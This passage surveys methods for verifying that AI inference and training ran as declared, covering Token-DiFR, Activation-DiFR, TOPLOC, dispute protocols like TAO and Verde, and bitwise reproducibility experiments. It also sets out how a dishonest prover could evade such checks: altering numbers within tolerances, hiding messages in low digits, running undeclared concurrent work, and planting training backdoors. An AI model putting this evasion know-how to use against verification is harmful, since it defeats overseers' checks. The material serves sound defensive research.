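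Token-DiFR averages the scores of a batch of N tokens, capping each score at a limit such as the 99.9th percentile of honest scores so that a few extreme values don't dominate. Averaging more tokens makes a small difference easier to detect. For Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights, the uncapped finite scores had a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.21, while the honest mean rounded to zero. Assuming the tokens are independent, the average of 30 scores has a standard error of 0.21/√30, or about 0.038, which is nearly as large as the difference in means. With 300 tokens, the standard error falls to 0.012.

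To set a threshold, the verifier scores batches from setups it knows to be honest and decides what share of them it is willing to reject by mistake. The researchers focused on thresholds that reject fewer than 1% of honest batches. That rate is still high for an accusation of cheating, since a verifier that checked 1,000 honest batches would wrongly flag up to ten. It is better to treat a flagged batch as a reason to examine more tokens from the same prover.

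The researchers used half of the tokens to choose the caps and fit their classifiers, and the other half to measure performance. But they fitted a separate classifier for each kind of deviation, using examples of that deviation, which a real verifier might not have. This matters because the best cap depended on the deviation, and a well-chosen cap could cut the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five. They recommend running several detectors in parallel. Each detector then needs a stricter threshold to keep false alarms from adding up.

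In one test, a server with a faulty sampler ignored the logits for 1% of tokens and picked at random from the two most probable candidates. A fault this rare barely changes the average score over all tokens, and for the largest model tested, the ordinary average was not enough to detect it. When the researchers set all scores below the 99.99th percentile to zero before averaging, so that only extreme scores counted, they detected the fault in every batch of 10,000 tokens.

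### Short fingerprints of the activations

When prover and verifier arrive at the same token, the text contains no evidence about the numbers that led to it. Activation-DiFR compares those numbers directly. At selected tokens, the prover takes the vector a of activations, which has 4,096 or more entries in modern language models, and multiplies it by a matrix P with only k rows. Both parties generate P from a shared seed, and its rows are random and perpendicular to one another. The verifier does the same with the vector â from its replay and measures the distance between the results:

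f = P·a, f̂ = P·â, d = ‖f − f̂‖

Each of the k numbers in f is a weighted sum of all the activations, so a deviation in any of them can affect it. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma shows that a random projection to enough dimensions approximately preserves distances between vectors. The prover has to modify its software to compute f and store it with the text, but the two parties do not need to share a sampling seed. In the tests, k ranged from 1 to 64, and each number took one byte. A fingerprint with k = 8 for one token in every 32 takes an average of a quarter of a byte per token, whereas a full vector of 4,096 bfloat16 activations takes 8,192 bytes.

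For comparison, the researchers used TOPLOC, an earlier method developed at the AI company Prime Intellect (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, *TOPLOC*, 2025). It records the 128 largest activations in the model's last hidden layer once every 32 tokens. Large activations are the most stable, because rounding errors most affect small values left over when larger ones nearly cancel. To save space, TOPLOC stores the positions and values as a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, which takes 258 bytes instead of the 262 kilobytes needed for the full activations of 32 tokens. The verifier recomputes the activations and accepts the output if no more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ and the remaining digits are close enough. Across different GPUs, attention kernels and ways of dividing the model, honest outputs never had more than 28 mismatches, while a changed system prompt always caused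 at least 67. The method made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues had chosen the thresholds after analysing results from the same experiments. They also found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit computation. A decentralised training run, *INTELLECT-2* (2025), later used TOPLOC to check the work of untrusted computers.

Activation-DiFR needs 25–75% less communication than earlier methods for the same accuracy, according to Karvonen and colleagues. They compared it with TOPLOC on a single task, detecting that a server had stored its KV cache (the intermediate results for earlier tokens) in 8 bits. For Llama-3.1-8B on matching GPUs, Activation-DiFR needed 0.31 bytes per token to reach a score of 0.999, where 1 is perfect, while TOPLOC needed 0.63 bytes per token. For the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, with the prover on an A100 and the verifier on a newer H200, the figures were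 7.25 and 32 bytes, a reduction slightly above the stated range. The researchers replaced TOPLOC's fixed thresholds with trained classifiers and varied how much data it recorded, so the comparison measures the information in each fingerprint rather than the performance of TOPLOC as its developers designed it.

Neither kind of activation fingerprint checks how the server chose its tokens. A match is evidence that the declared model processed the text, but the text may have come from somewhere else. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a prover using a model that needs less compute would gain nothing, because it would still have to run the declared model to produce valid fingerprints. This is only partly convincing, since reading a finished text in one pass takes less compute than generating it. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC cannot detect a smaller model doing the decoding. For critical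 uses, *DiFR* recommends combining the activation test with Token-DiFR, which does check the choice of tokens.

### Which deviations the tests detected

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its weights for each token. Each model answered 2,000 prompts with up to 512 tokens per answer. The reference setup was vLLM on an H200 GPU in bfloat16, at a temperature of 1. To sample honest variation, the researchers also ran the models on A100s, on groups of four GPUs that shared each matrix multiplication, and with a different program, Hugging Face Transformers. They introduced one deviation at a time, such as 4-bit weights, an 8-bit KV cache, the wrong seed, a temperature of 1.1 or a faulty sampler.

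They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen deviant batch scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows a stricter version for Token-DiFR on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the most difficult of the three models. This version counts only thresholds that reject fewer than 1% of honest batches, scaled so that guessing still gives about 0.5.

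| Tokens per batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit KV cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The headline result of *DiFR* is an AUC above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens, but that figure includes thresholds with many false alarms. Counting only thresholds with few false alarms, the AUC at 300 tokens is 0.98. With the usual scaling, this means the test caught about 95% of the quantized batches, averaged over those thresholds. The 0.72 for the 8-bit cache at 1,000 tokens, on the same restricted measure, corresponds to about 44%. On the two smaller models, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect every deviation, including the change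 in temperature.

The batches were drawn at random from the tokens of many answers, so a result for 1,000 tokens applies to a server's output as a whole. It does not show whether the server produced any particular answer honestly. A single answer often has fewer than 1,000 tokens, and the scores within it may be less independent than those of tokens from unrelated texts.

Activation-DiFR needed far less output. On the same model and the stricter measure, it scored 0.99 for 4-bit weights with two tokens and 1.00 with four. For the 8-bit cache, it scored 0.93 with eight tokens and nearly 1.00 with 16. It could not detect the wrong seed, because the seed does not affect the activations for a given text, yet it scored up to 0.87 on the unrestricted measure. The researchers attribute results of this kind to the experiment's design. The honest batches came from several setups and the deviant ones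 from only one, so a classifier could learn to recognise the hardware. Restricting false alarms lowered the score to 0.51.

A simpler test, cross-entropy, ignores the seed and measures only how probable the prover's tokens are under the declared model, averaged over a text. It usually needed about five to ten times as many tokens as Token-DiFR to detect deviations such as quantization. It was also easy to evade, since adjusting the temperature of a quantized model could restore the average to its normal value. Cross-entropy detectors then did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR remained accurate. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, however, cross-entropy detected the change in temperature that Token-DiFR missed, because a higher temperature makes improbable tokens more common.

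In November 2025 the researchers also tested five companies' public services for Llama-3.1-8B, at temperature zero and with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's scores fell between those of the bfloat16 reference and the version with an 8-bit cache, and Silicon Flow's were close to those of an 8-bit model. Both results matched what the companies advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra scored higher. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older conversation format with a different system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score shows that the computation differed from the reference, but not whether the cause was a degraded model or something else.

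### How honest variation limits detection

Pooling more tokens averages out random fluctuations but does not remove systematic differences between honest setups. Suppose the noisiest setup a verifier accepts has an average capped score of μ. As the batches grow, the verifier can lower the threshold toward μ, but not below it without rejecting that setup. A deviation whose average is lower than μ therefore passes however many tokens the verifier examines. The last column of the table fits this explanation. At a temperature of 1.1, the unrestricted AUC rose to 0.77 with 10,000 tokens, so the deviation stood out from some of the honest batches. The stricter measure never rose above 0.50, because the noisier honest batches scored at least as high.

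The scores for Qwen3-30B-A3B show how large honest variation can be. Before capping, the average was 0.05 with 4-bit weights and 0.06 for the supposedly honest run with Hugging Face Transformers. An honest A100 and the 8-bit cache both averaged 0.02. Capping helps distinguish these two because more of the A100's average came from a few extreme values, which the cap cuts off. One token in 1,000 scored above 4.02 on the A100, compared with 1.80 for the 8-bit cache. Even with capping, when the researchers counted Hugging Face Transformers as honest, they could detect 4-bit weights but had difficulty detecting the 8-bit cache. They left that program out of their main results for this model because they judged its deviation too large to treat as harmless noise.

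That decision is defensible, but it makes the detection rates depend partly on a judgement about which setups count as honest. Karvonen and colleagues also suggest a simpler way to calibrate the test. The verifier runs one reference setup, introduces a small change such as an 8-bit cache, and accepts any score up to the one that results. This makes the judgement explicit, but it also lets a prover use an 8-bit cache without declaring it. With either method, a test that accepts several GPUs treats the fingerprint as noise, so it can support the output claim but gives little support to the setup claim.

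Other verification schemes face the same limit. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the prover supplies a cryptographic proof instead of a replay, but the proof still allows a bounded numerical deviation from a full-precision version of the model. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) concerns files of quantized weights, which a verifier can check by repeating the quantization. When honest repetitions differ between computers, the smallest detectable alteration grows with the range of computers the verifier has to allow. In one 4-bit format, the smallest detectable alteration was between 0.02% and 0.2% of the weights. Tolerating variation also leaves some of a model's output unverified. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) bounded this remainder at under 0.5% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and Cankaya notes that statistical schemes cannot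 eliminate it.

The most direct remedy is to accept fewer setups. When the verifier used the same type of GPU and serving program as the prover and divided the model in the same way, Token-DiFR detected even the change in temperature on Qwen3-30B-A3B within a few thousand tokens. About 99.9% of that model's tokens matched the replay when the prover used the reference setup, compared with 97% when it used an A100. A verifier can go further by setting a separate tolerance for each operation in the network, or by reproducing the prover's reduction order so closely that it needs no tolerance.

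## Settling disputes over inference and training step by step

Researchers have built both remedies into protocols under which a prover's result stands unless somebody challenges it. The challenger, who acts as the verifier, reruns the computation. If its result conflicts with the prover's, the two parties narrow the conflict down to one small step, and a judge reruns that step to decide who is right. The judge needs little computing power, so it could be a court or the customer. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes such a protocol for training, in which the parties' results must match bit for bit. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026; first issued in October 2025 as *NAO*) describes one for inference, in which honest results may differ by a defined amount.

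### Finding the first disagreement

During the computation, the prover saves intermediate results at agreed points, such as the network's weights after each training step, and calculates a hash of each. With the common SHA-256 method, a hash is 32 bytes long whatever the size of the data. Nobody knows how to find two sets of data with the same SHA-256 hash, so publishing a hash commits the prover to the data without revealing it.

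To avoid publishing a hash for every step, the prover arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree. It hashes them in pairs, then repeats this with the new hashes until only one, the root, remains. Changing any intermediate result would change the root. The challenger builds a tree from its own run, and if the roots match, there is nothing to dispute.

Suppose a training run has 1,024 steps and the prover secretly altered the data at step 700. The two parties' weights match through step 699 and differ from then on. In each round, the parties compare the hash in the tree that covers the first half of the steps still in question. If their versions of that hash differ, the first disagreement is in that half; otherwise, it is in the other half.

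| Round | Steps covered by the hash | Hashes | Steps still in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–512 | same | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 513–768 | different | 513–768 |
| 3 | 513–640 | same | 641–768 |
| 4 | 641–704 | different | 641–704 |
| 5 | 641–672 | same | 673–704 |
| 6 | 673–688 | same | 689–704 |
| 7 | 689–696 | same | 697–704 |
| 8 | 697–700 | different | 697–700 |
| 9 | 697–698 | same | 699–700 |
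| 10 | 699 | same | 700 |

After ten rounds, the parties agree on the weights after step 699 and disagree on those after step 700. The judge loads the agreed weights, runs step 700 on the agreed data and checks which party's hash matches the result. The judge therefore reruns 1/1,024 of the original computation. A run of a million steps would take 20 rounds. The procedure also protects an honest prover, because a challenger that makes a false accusation loses when the judge reruns the step. Srivastava and colleagues adapted the search from a blockchain protocol. In their version, a prover fails the audit if it doesn't reveal a requested hash in time.

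These methods assume that honest parties get identical bits. If their chips round differently, their hashes differ after the first step, so every search for the first disagreement ends there.

### Why the same data and seed give different weights

In each training step, a forward pass computes the network's error on a batch of examples, a backward pass computes how the error depends on each weight, and an update adjusts the weights. The next step starts from the adjusted weights, so a rounding difference carries over and can grow. Inference, by contrast, starts each new request from the same weights.

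Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. They used three types of NVIDIA GPU, the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti, with the same software, data order and seed, and turned on the available deterministic settings. Runs on the same type of GPU always produced the same weights, but the weights differed between types, and the differences grew as training went on. The image classifier's accuracy ranged from 89.9% to 90.7%.

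The two types of GPU produce different results mainly because their reduction order differs. The Titan XP has 3,840 cores and the A40 has 10,752, so the software divides a matrix multiplication differently on each. The researchers also mention memory delays, but these probably explain little here, since each type of GPU repeated its own results exactly.

Even the random numbers could differ between GPUs. With the same seed, PyTorch gave the same numbers on five types of GPU for requests of up to 40,960 numbers. With one more, the oldest GPU produced different numbers from the others. The researchers therefore generated longer lists in pieces of at most 40,960.

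### Recording which way each number was rounded

Computing each layer in 64 bits and then rounding its output to 32 removes most of the rounding differences between the two GPUs, but not all of them. The 64-bit results differ only in their last digits, which the rounding almost always discards. When two results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, though, they round to different 32-bit values. Such cases are rare, but in the experiments there were enough of them for the models to diverge.

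The prover therefore keeps a log of whether it rounded each number up or down, and the verifier uses the log to correct its own rounding. For example, suppose both parties round to one decimal place. The prover computes 1.0501, rounds it to 1.1 and logs "up". The verifier computes 1.0499, which it would normally round to 1.0. Because the log contains "up", it rounds to 1.1 instead, so both parties have the same value.

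A verifier that always followed the log would introduce new errors. If the prover computes 1.0001 and the verifier computes 0.9999, both get 1.0 when rounding to one decimal place, although the prover rounds down and the verifier rounds up. If the verifier copied "down", it would get 0.9. The prover therefore logs a direction only if rounding moved the value by more than a threshold, and otherwise logs "ignore". A threshold of just over a quarter of the spacing between 32-bit numbers was enough for the common types of layer.

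With these logs, the verifier reproduced the prover's weights exactly for both models and every pairing of the three GPUs. The table gives the reported resource use per training step.

| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log entries | 456 million | 92 million |
| Size of compressed log | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Entries the verifier had to use | about 25 | about 21 |
| Time without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
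| Prover's time | 28 s | 11 s |
| Verifier's time | 31 s | 13.5 s |

The logs are this small only because each byte holds five three-way entries. Even so, the ResNet-50 run had about 78,000 steps, and at 96 MB per step the logs would take up about 7.5 terabytes. In an earlier scheme, proof-of-learning, the prover stores the weights instead. For GPT-2 that would take 2.78 GB per step, about 140 times as much as the log. For ResNet-50 the log may not save space, since a 32-bit copy of the 23 million weights takes 92 MB. Almost all of the logged entries will go unused, but nobody can predict which two dozen the verifier will need.

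The log also gives a dishonest prover some influence over the result. A prover that knows the verifier's GPU can find the n numbers that lie close enough to a boundary for the verifier to accept either direction, and choose among 2ⁿ possible models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this is too little freedom to plant a particular backdoor, because all of those models result from the agreed data and settings. Changing the order of the data moved the weights more than 100 times as far as changing the GPU did. They leave a full analysis to future work.

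These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they come from a prototype on single GPUs, with models far smaller than those in current use. The prototype did show that real networks could be replayed exactly across chips. It took six seconds per step on a task for which a zero-knowledge proof took 22 minutes.

### Fixing the order instead of logging it

A year later, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) removed the log in *Verde* because, they argued, nothing guarantees that the differences between two GPUs stay within the extra digits. Their library, RepOps, adds numbers in the same order on every GPU. In a matrix multiplication, for example, many threads compute different entries of the result in parallel, but the products for each entry are always added in order, from first to last.

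Compared with ordinary PyTorch in 32-bit arithmetic, RepOps made a one-billion-parameter Llama model take 58% longer for inference and 67% longer for training on an A100. On the smaller T4, inference took 218% longer and training 374% longer. RepOps supported only 32-bit arithmetic at the time, and its method requires hardware that follows the IEEE 754 standard, which tensor cores do not. A company that normally trains in bfloat16 on tensor cores would therefore slow down by more than these percentages.

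*Verde* also reduces the computation needed for the search. Hashing the weights and optimizer data of an 8-billion-parameter model took about 15 seconds, too long to repeat after every training step. The parties therefore save perhaps 20 states during training. In a dispute, they rerun only the interval between the last state they agree on and the next, saving 20 states within it. They repeat this process until they reach a single step, rerunning less than 6% of the training in total. They then compare hashes within that step to find the first operator, such as one matrix multiplication, where their inputs match but their outputs differ. Rerunning one operator takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. If at least one party is honest, the judge always accepts the correct result.

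### Limits for a single operator

Yao and colleagues let the prover use NVIDIA's ordinary kernels, and they accept that honest results will differ. Their protocol sets two limits for every operator in the network.

One limit follows from the rules of IEEE 754. In 32-bit arithmetic, each addition changes the result by a relative error of at most u = 2⁻²⁴. When a computer adds n numbers x₁ to xₙ one after another, a number can pass through up to n − 1 roundings, and in the worst case they all push the sum in the same direction. If s is the exact sum and ŝ the computed one, then

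|ŝ − s| ≤ γₙ₋₁ · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|), where γₖ = k·u / (1 − k·u)

For 4,096 numbers, γₖ is about 0.00024. The limit holds whatever order the numbers are added in, so it applies to different chips. But it is very loose, because rounding errors usually cancel out in part. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, γₖ can be replaced by roughly 4u√k. The resulting limit holds with at least 99.93% probability and is 16 times tighter for 4,096 numbers. Both limits cover the rounding within one operator, for given inputs. Carrying worst-case errors forward through a deep network would give limits too wide to be useful.

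The other limit comes from measurement. The researchers ran 50 inputs through each model on different GPUs and compared every operator's output between each pair of GPUs. Each output is an array of numbers whose shape can vary with the input, so they recorded percentiles of the differences, such as the size that 90% of them stayed below. For each percentile, they multiplied the largest value from any comparison by three to set the threshold. An output passes if its differences stay below the threshold at every percentile. For language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

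### How a dispute over inference proceeds

The model's owner first commits to the model's weights, its sequence of operators and the measured thresholds. The prover then runs a request and publishes a hash of the input and output. A challenger can open a dispute if its own result differs from the prover's by more than the thresholds allow. The prover then divides the operators into consecutive groups and commits to the numbers that enter and leave each group. The challenger reruns the groups and names the first one whose output differs by more than a threshold, thereby accepting everything before it. The prover divides that group in turn. Hashes bind the prover to its numbers, but the challenger needs the numbers themselves to find the disagreement, because hashes differ even between honest runs.

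With two groups per round, the search took 11 to 13 rounds for models of 1,000 to 5,000 operators. For one of these models, using 12 or more groups per round reduced the search to about three rounds. Over the whole dispute, the challenger did the equivalent of 0.39 to 1.24 forward passes of computation.

At the last operator, the parties agree on the inputs and the challenger computes a reference output. If any number in the prover's output differs from the reference by more than the theoretical limit, the prover must prove otherwise or lose. If all the numbers are within that limit, a committee decides. Each member runs the operator, compares the result with the measured thresholds and votes. The committee's check is tighter but requires an honest majority, whereas the theoretical check does not depend on anyone's honesty.

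Yao and colleagues tested the protocol on ResNet-152, the language models BERT-large and Qwen3-8B, and the image generator Stable Diffusion v1-5, using NVIDIA A100, H100, RTX 4090 and RTX 6000 GPUs. The settings needed for the protocol made Qwen3-8B 0.3% slower. As with *Verde*, the baseline is 32-bit arithmetic, and the researchers had switched off the shorter number format that tensor cores can use to speed it up. The 0.3% therefore doesn't include the slowdown from giving up 16-bit inference.

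Honest runs on 1,000 inputs led to no disputes, but the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 0.3%, the 95% confidence limit after 1,000 trials without a failure. Runs on new chips or with new software libraries may also exceed the thresholds until someone measures them again.

The researchers also simulated a prover that alters intermediate numbers to change the model's answer while staying within the limits. No attack succeeded against the measured thresholds, even when they were three times as loose. Against the probabilistic version of the theoretical limit, up to 2.4% of attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded. Against the worst-case version, up to 12.6% succeeded on Qwen3-8B and up to 58.6% on BERT-large. The committee is therefore essential to the protocol's security, at least against a careful attacker. The study did not test whether a prover could hide a message in the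 last digits, which can be done without changing any answer.

An unchallenged result stands, so cheating must be unprofitable even if few results are checked. In *TAO*, the prover pays a deposit that it forfeits if it loses a dispute. If checks catch 5% of cheating and there are no false alarms, the penalty must exceed 20 times what the prover saves by cheating. That may work for a company selling cheap inference, but it is less suitable for Cankaya's scenario, in which a state complies only where cheating would probably be detected.

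### Exact agreement or a tolerance

A judge can settle a dispute most easily when the parties' results are supposed to match exactly. If the parties agree on an operator's inputs, any difference in its output proves that someone departed from the declared computation, so the judge doesn't need a committee or a table of thresholds. The parties exchange only short hashes until the last step, but the prover has to store rounding logs or give up its fastest kernels. Allowing a tolerance burdens the prover much less, but somebody has to decide how large it should be, and the prover can alter results freely within it.

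The case for exactness is stronger for training than for inference. In a single forward pass, differences between GPUs stay small, and Yao and colleagues found no systematic growth from the first operator to the last. Over thousands of training steps, the differences accumulate, and a tolerance wide enough for honest runs also accepts dishonest ones. Other researchers have forged proofs for proof-of-learning, which compares weights approximately. A verifier can limit the accumulation by restarting each replay from a state the prover has committed to. *OVIG* (2026) describes a protocol of this kind. A committee replays short stretches of training, and an honest replay may still give slightly different results.

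None of these methods provides much evidence for the setup claim. RepOps gives the same numbers on every supported GPU, rounding logs let the verifier's GPU match the prover's results, and *TAO*'s thresholds deliberately cover several GPU types. To keep the fingerprint, the prover would have to use kernels that give the same results every time on one type of chip. The verifier would then need the same type of chip or, as later work has attempted, a CPU program that reproduces that chip's rounding.

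### What makes training harder to replay

Training results are harder to repeat than inference results, even on identical chips, partly because of the backward pass. When a model reads a text, many later tokens use the stored values of an earlier token. In the backward pass, each later token contributes to the gradient for those values, which is used to work out how to adjust the weights. Parallel threads compute these contributions and usually combine them by atomic addition, so the order of addition depends on timing.

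*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes kernels that avoid this in three places:

- In attention, each of the GPU's cores adds its contributions in a separate area of memory, and a final step combines these areas in a fixed order.
- In mixture-of-experts layers, where chips send tokens to one another, the software decides the order of the tokens beforehand and gives each sending chip its own area, so the order of arrival no longer matters.
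- In one small multiplication that needs split-K for speed, the kernel stores the partial sums separately and a second kernel adds them in order.

DeepSeek also made its kernels batch-invariant. It replaced cuBLAS with its own matrix library, which it reports matches or beats the speed of standard split-K methods in most major cases. For attention, it wrote two kernels, one for full loads and one for the remainder, that add numbers in the same order. DeepSeek calls the overall overhead "minimal" but gives no figure, so outsiders cannot compare it with the slowdowns others have measured. Its engineers wanted to trace faults, such as sudden jumps in the training error, and to get identical numbers in training and inference, rather than to support verification. This suggests that some developers will accept the overhead of repeatable training even when no agreement requires it.

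The other obstacle is the number of chips. In a large run, each chip processes part of the batch, and the chips then add up their gradients over the network. Common methods pass partial sums around a ring or up a tree, so the reduction order depends on how many chips take part and how they are connected. The 2024 protocol and *Verde* both left distributed training to future work. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the chips exchange their gradients first, and each chip adds up its own share in 32 bits. DeepSeek did this to avoid accumulating errors, but a sum on one chip is also easier to keep in a fixed order. Some gradients are rounded up or down at random before the exchange, so a verifier's replay would have to repeat those random choices. For multiplications that several chips share, Xin and colleagues point to a set of kernels called TBIK, which use the same reduction order regardless of the number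 of chips.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) report the most complete solution so far in *OPEN-1B*. They work at Gensyn, the company behind *Verde*, and trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters on a cluster. Anyone can replay a single training step on one NVIDIA GPU, an ordinary CPU or an Apple computer and compare every bit. To make this possible, they fixed the order of the gradient sums so that one device can carry them out in sequence. The order of the training data depends only on the seed and the data files, not on the number of chips. The software calculates each random number directly from the seed and its position in the list, which avoids the mismatches found in 2024. It also removes differences between chips. Apple's GPUs, for example, replace extremely small numbers with zero, so RepOps makes all other processors do the same.

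A replay must also start from the complete state of the training run. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) list what this includes besides the weights: the optimizer's running averages of earlier gradients, the state of the random number generator, the learning-rate schedule and the position in the data. With all of these saved, they exactly reproduced 2,100 steps of fine-tuning in bfloat16 on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. These models are around 100 times the size of the GPT-2 model of 2024, but they were fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

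### Who repeats the training run

Finding the first disagreement takes the judge little computation, but the challenger must first repeat the whole run. Few organisations could afford to do that for the largest models. Donaghy and colleagues propose dividing the work among many volunteers, each of whom checks individual steps.

Xia and colleagues have the verifier replay a random sample of steps. The prover commits to its records before it learns which steps the verifier will choose. If the verifier checks ten of a run's 200 steps, it has a 5% chance of finding a single altered step and a 41% chance of finding at least one of ten altered steps. These odds are low when a small change matters, and Donaghy and colleagues note that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor.

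A verifier can focus the sample on steps where the reported error or update size looks unusual. In tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this cut audit time by 49% and 67% for two kinds of tampering with the learning rate, at the same 90% target for selecting an altered step. However, the researchers set the sample sizes using their knowledge of the tampering, which a real verifier would lack. Skipped updates rarely looked unusual. In a 7-billion-parameter model, only one of 15 fell into the group that the method checks most closely, and when none did, the audit took 38% longer than one with a purely random sample.

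## Which changes a replay can detect

A prover has to use special software or store rounding logs to make training exactly repeatable. Inference may need neither, because each request starts from the same weights and a typical forward pass contains no atomic additions. Cankaya, of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tested whether standard programs for running language models produce bit-for-bit identical results when rerun. Cankaya also changed one part of the setup at a time to find out which changes alter the numbers. A December 2025 post, *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature*, summarised the results, and the June 2026 paper gave a fuller account.

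### Design of the experiments

Cankaya rented NVIDIA GPUs from the cloud companies RunPod and Vast.ai and ran models on them with two common programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers. Both programs ran unmodified, without the deterministic settings that PyTorch and CUDA offer. The models came from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families, with weights in formats from bfloat16 down to 4-bit integers. Most prompts were natural-language texts of about 10,000 tokens.

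Comparing two decode runs is only meaningful if both process the same text. Cankaya therefore used teacher forcing, in which the experimenter supplies each next token regardless of which token the model would have chosen.

The measure of difference was the L2 distance. For two lists of n numbers, a and b, it is

d = √((a₁ − b₁)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²)

A distance of zero means every pair of numbers is equal. Cankaya used Transformers to extract log-probabilities, key vectors (part of the KV cache) and sometimes hidden states, the activations that pass from one layer to the next. vLLM's public interface gives only log-probabilities, and one test of batch sizes used just the five highest at each of the last three positions. A zero distance between so few numbers is weaker evidence of an identical computation than a zero distance between hidden states, which contain thousands.

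### Repeated runs and the exception

Repeated runs with the same setup gave a distance of exactly zero in both prefill and decode, except with one type of kernel. The setup included the chip model, software versions, quantization format and kernel, batch size, and degree of tensor parallelism (the number of GPUs that share each matrix multiplication). In one test, Cankaya ran the same prompt ten times on each of seven GPU products, and each product reproduced its own result every time. Three mixture-of-experts models, including GLM-4.6, also gave identical results across runs with contexts of about 120,000 tokens, even though several GPUs shared the work.

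This is much better than the record of the image classifiers Schlögl and colleagues ran on GPUs, where 39 of 99 outputs did not repeat. In those runs, TensorFlow chose its algorithms by timing them, whereas cuBLAS follows fixed rules, so a brief delay inside the computer does not affect its choice.

Different physical copies of a chip also gave the same bits. An A100 on a plug-in card at RunPod matched an A100 in a server module at Vast.ai. Manufacturers commonly disable defective cores, but every A100 ships with 108 of its 128 cores active, so the software divides the work in the same way. A verifier can therefore check the prover's computation on its own A100, but a match cannot show which A100 the prover used.

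Some models with integer weights were the exception. Kimi-K2-Thinking, for example, gave different log-probabilities when Cankaya repeated a run. To find the cause, Cankaya tested Qwen3-8B, changing only how vLLM stored and unpacked its weights. AWQ and GPTQ are two methods of quantizing weights, here to 4 bits. The AWQ version gave identical results on repeated runs, as did the GPTQ version with a kernel named Marlin. With Marlin switched off, vLLM ran the GPTQ version with another kernel, exllama, and repeated runs gave different results.

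The GPTQ weights were the same with both kernels, so neither the model nor the number format can explain the difference. The explanation is in exllama's source code, where several lines use atomic addition to combine partial results. Rewriting those lines and running exllama again would have been a more direct test. Cankaya concludes that atomic addition was the only source of real randomness in these experiments and that it has become rare in inference software. A prover could still choose such a kernel deliberately to excuse mismatches, so a verification agreement would have to exclude kernels that use atomic addition.

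### Changed settings on the same chip model

Once repeated runs match exactly, a replay can detect any difference between the claimed setup and the real one that changes the numbers even slightly. The table combines the lists in *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature* with the later results from Cankaya.

| What changes | Effect on the numbers |
|---|---|
| Attention method | They change |
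| Quantization method, even at the same number of bits | They change |
| Tensor parallelism | They change |
| CUDA version | They change if the update affects the kernels in use |
| Batch size in decode | They usually change |
| Batch size in prefill | They usually change for short texts, but not above about 4,000 tokens |
| Content of other requests in the batch | No change |
| Pipeline parallelism | No change |
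| Concurrent CUDA streams | No change |

Tensor parallelism and pipeline parallelism behave differently because only tensor parallelism splits sums. Several GPUs each compute part of a sum and the parts are then combined, so the number of GPUs affects the reduction order. In pipeline parallelism, each GPU computes whole layers and passes the finished activations to the next. Cankaya ran Mistral Small 3 with pipeline parallelism on one, two and four A100s and got identical results, as expected if adding GPUs only adds data transfers.

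Only some software updates changed the computed values. CUDA 12.8 and 12.9 gave the same bits on an A100 in all 29 layers that Cankaya sampled, and NVIDIA's release notes list no additions for the A100 between those versions. A replay on an A100 therefore cannot distinguish the two, although a replay on another chip might. Between CUDA 11.8 and 12.1, the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B changed by 1–5% of their magnitude as differences accumulated from layer to layer. The release notes list changes to the matrix kernels between those versions.

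The last row of the table is a problem for the exclusivity claim. CUDA streams are queues of work that a GPU can process at the same time. If concurrent streams leave the numbers unchanged, a prover could run a second job alongside the declared one without changing the declared job's fingerprint. Unreported work affects the rounding only if it changes the shape of the declared computation, for example by enlarging the batch.

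### When batch size leaves a trace

In the December 2025 post, Cankaya listed batch size in prefill among the settings that a replay cannot detect. The later paper limits this to long texts. With short texts, adding other requests to the batch generally changed the results. As the texts grew longer, the differences disappeared, first between the larger batch sizes and then, above about 4,000 tokens, between all of them.

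Cankaya explains this by the number of rows in the matrices that the GPU multiplies. In prefill, the number of rows is the batch size times the length of the text. A 100-token prompt gives 100 rows on its own, and a batch of 16 such prompts gives 1,600. With 100 rows, the library may split each sum to keep more of the GPU's cores busy, which is less necessary with 1,600. A 10,000-token prompt has enough rows to fill the GPU on its own, so adding requests to the batch doesn't change the choice of kernel.

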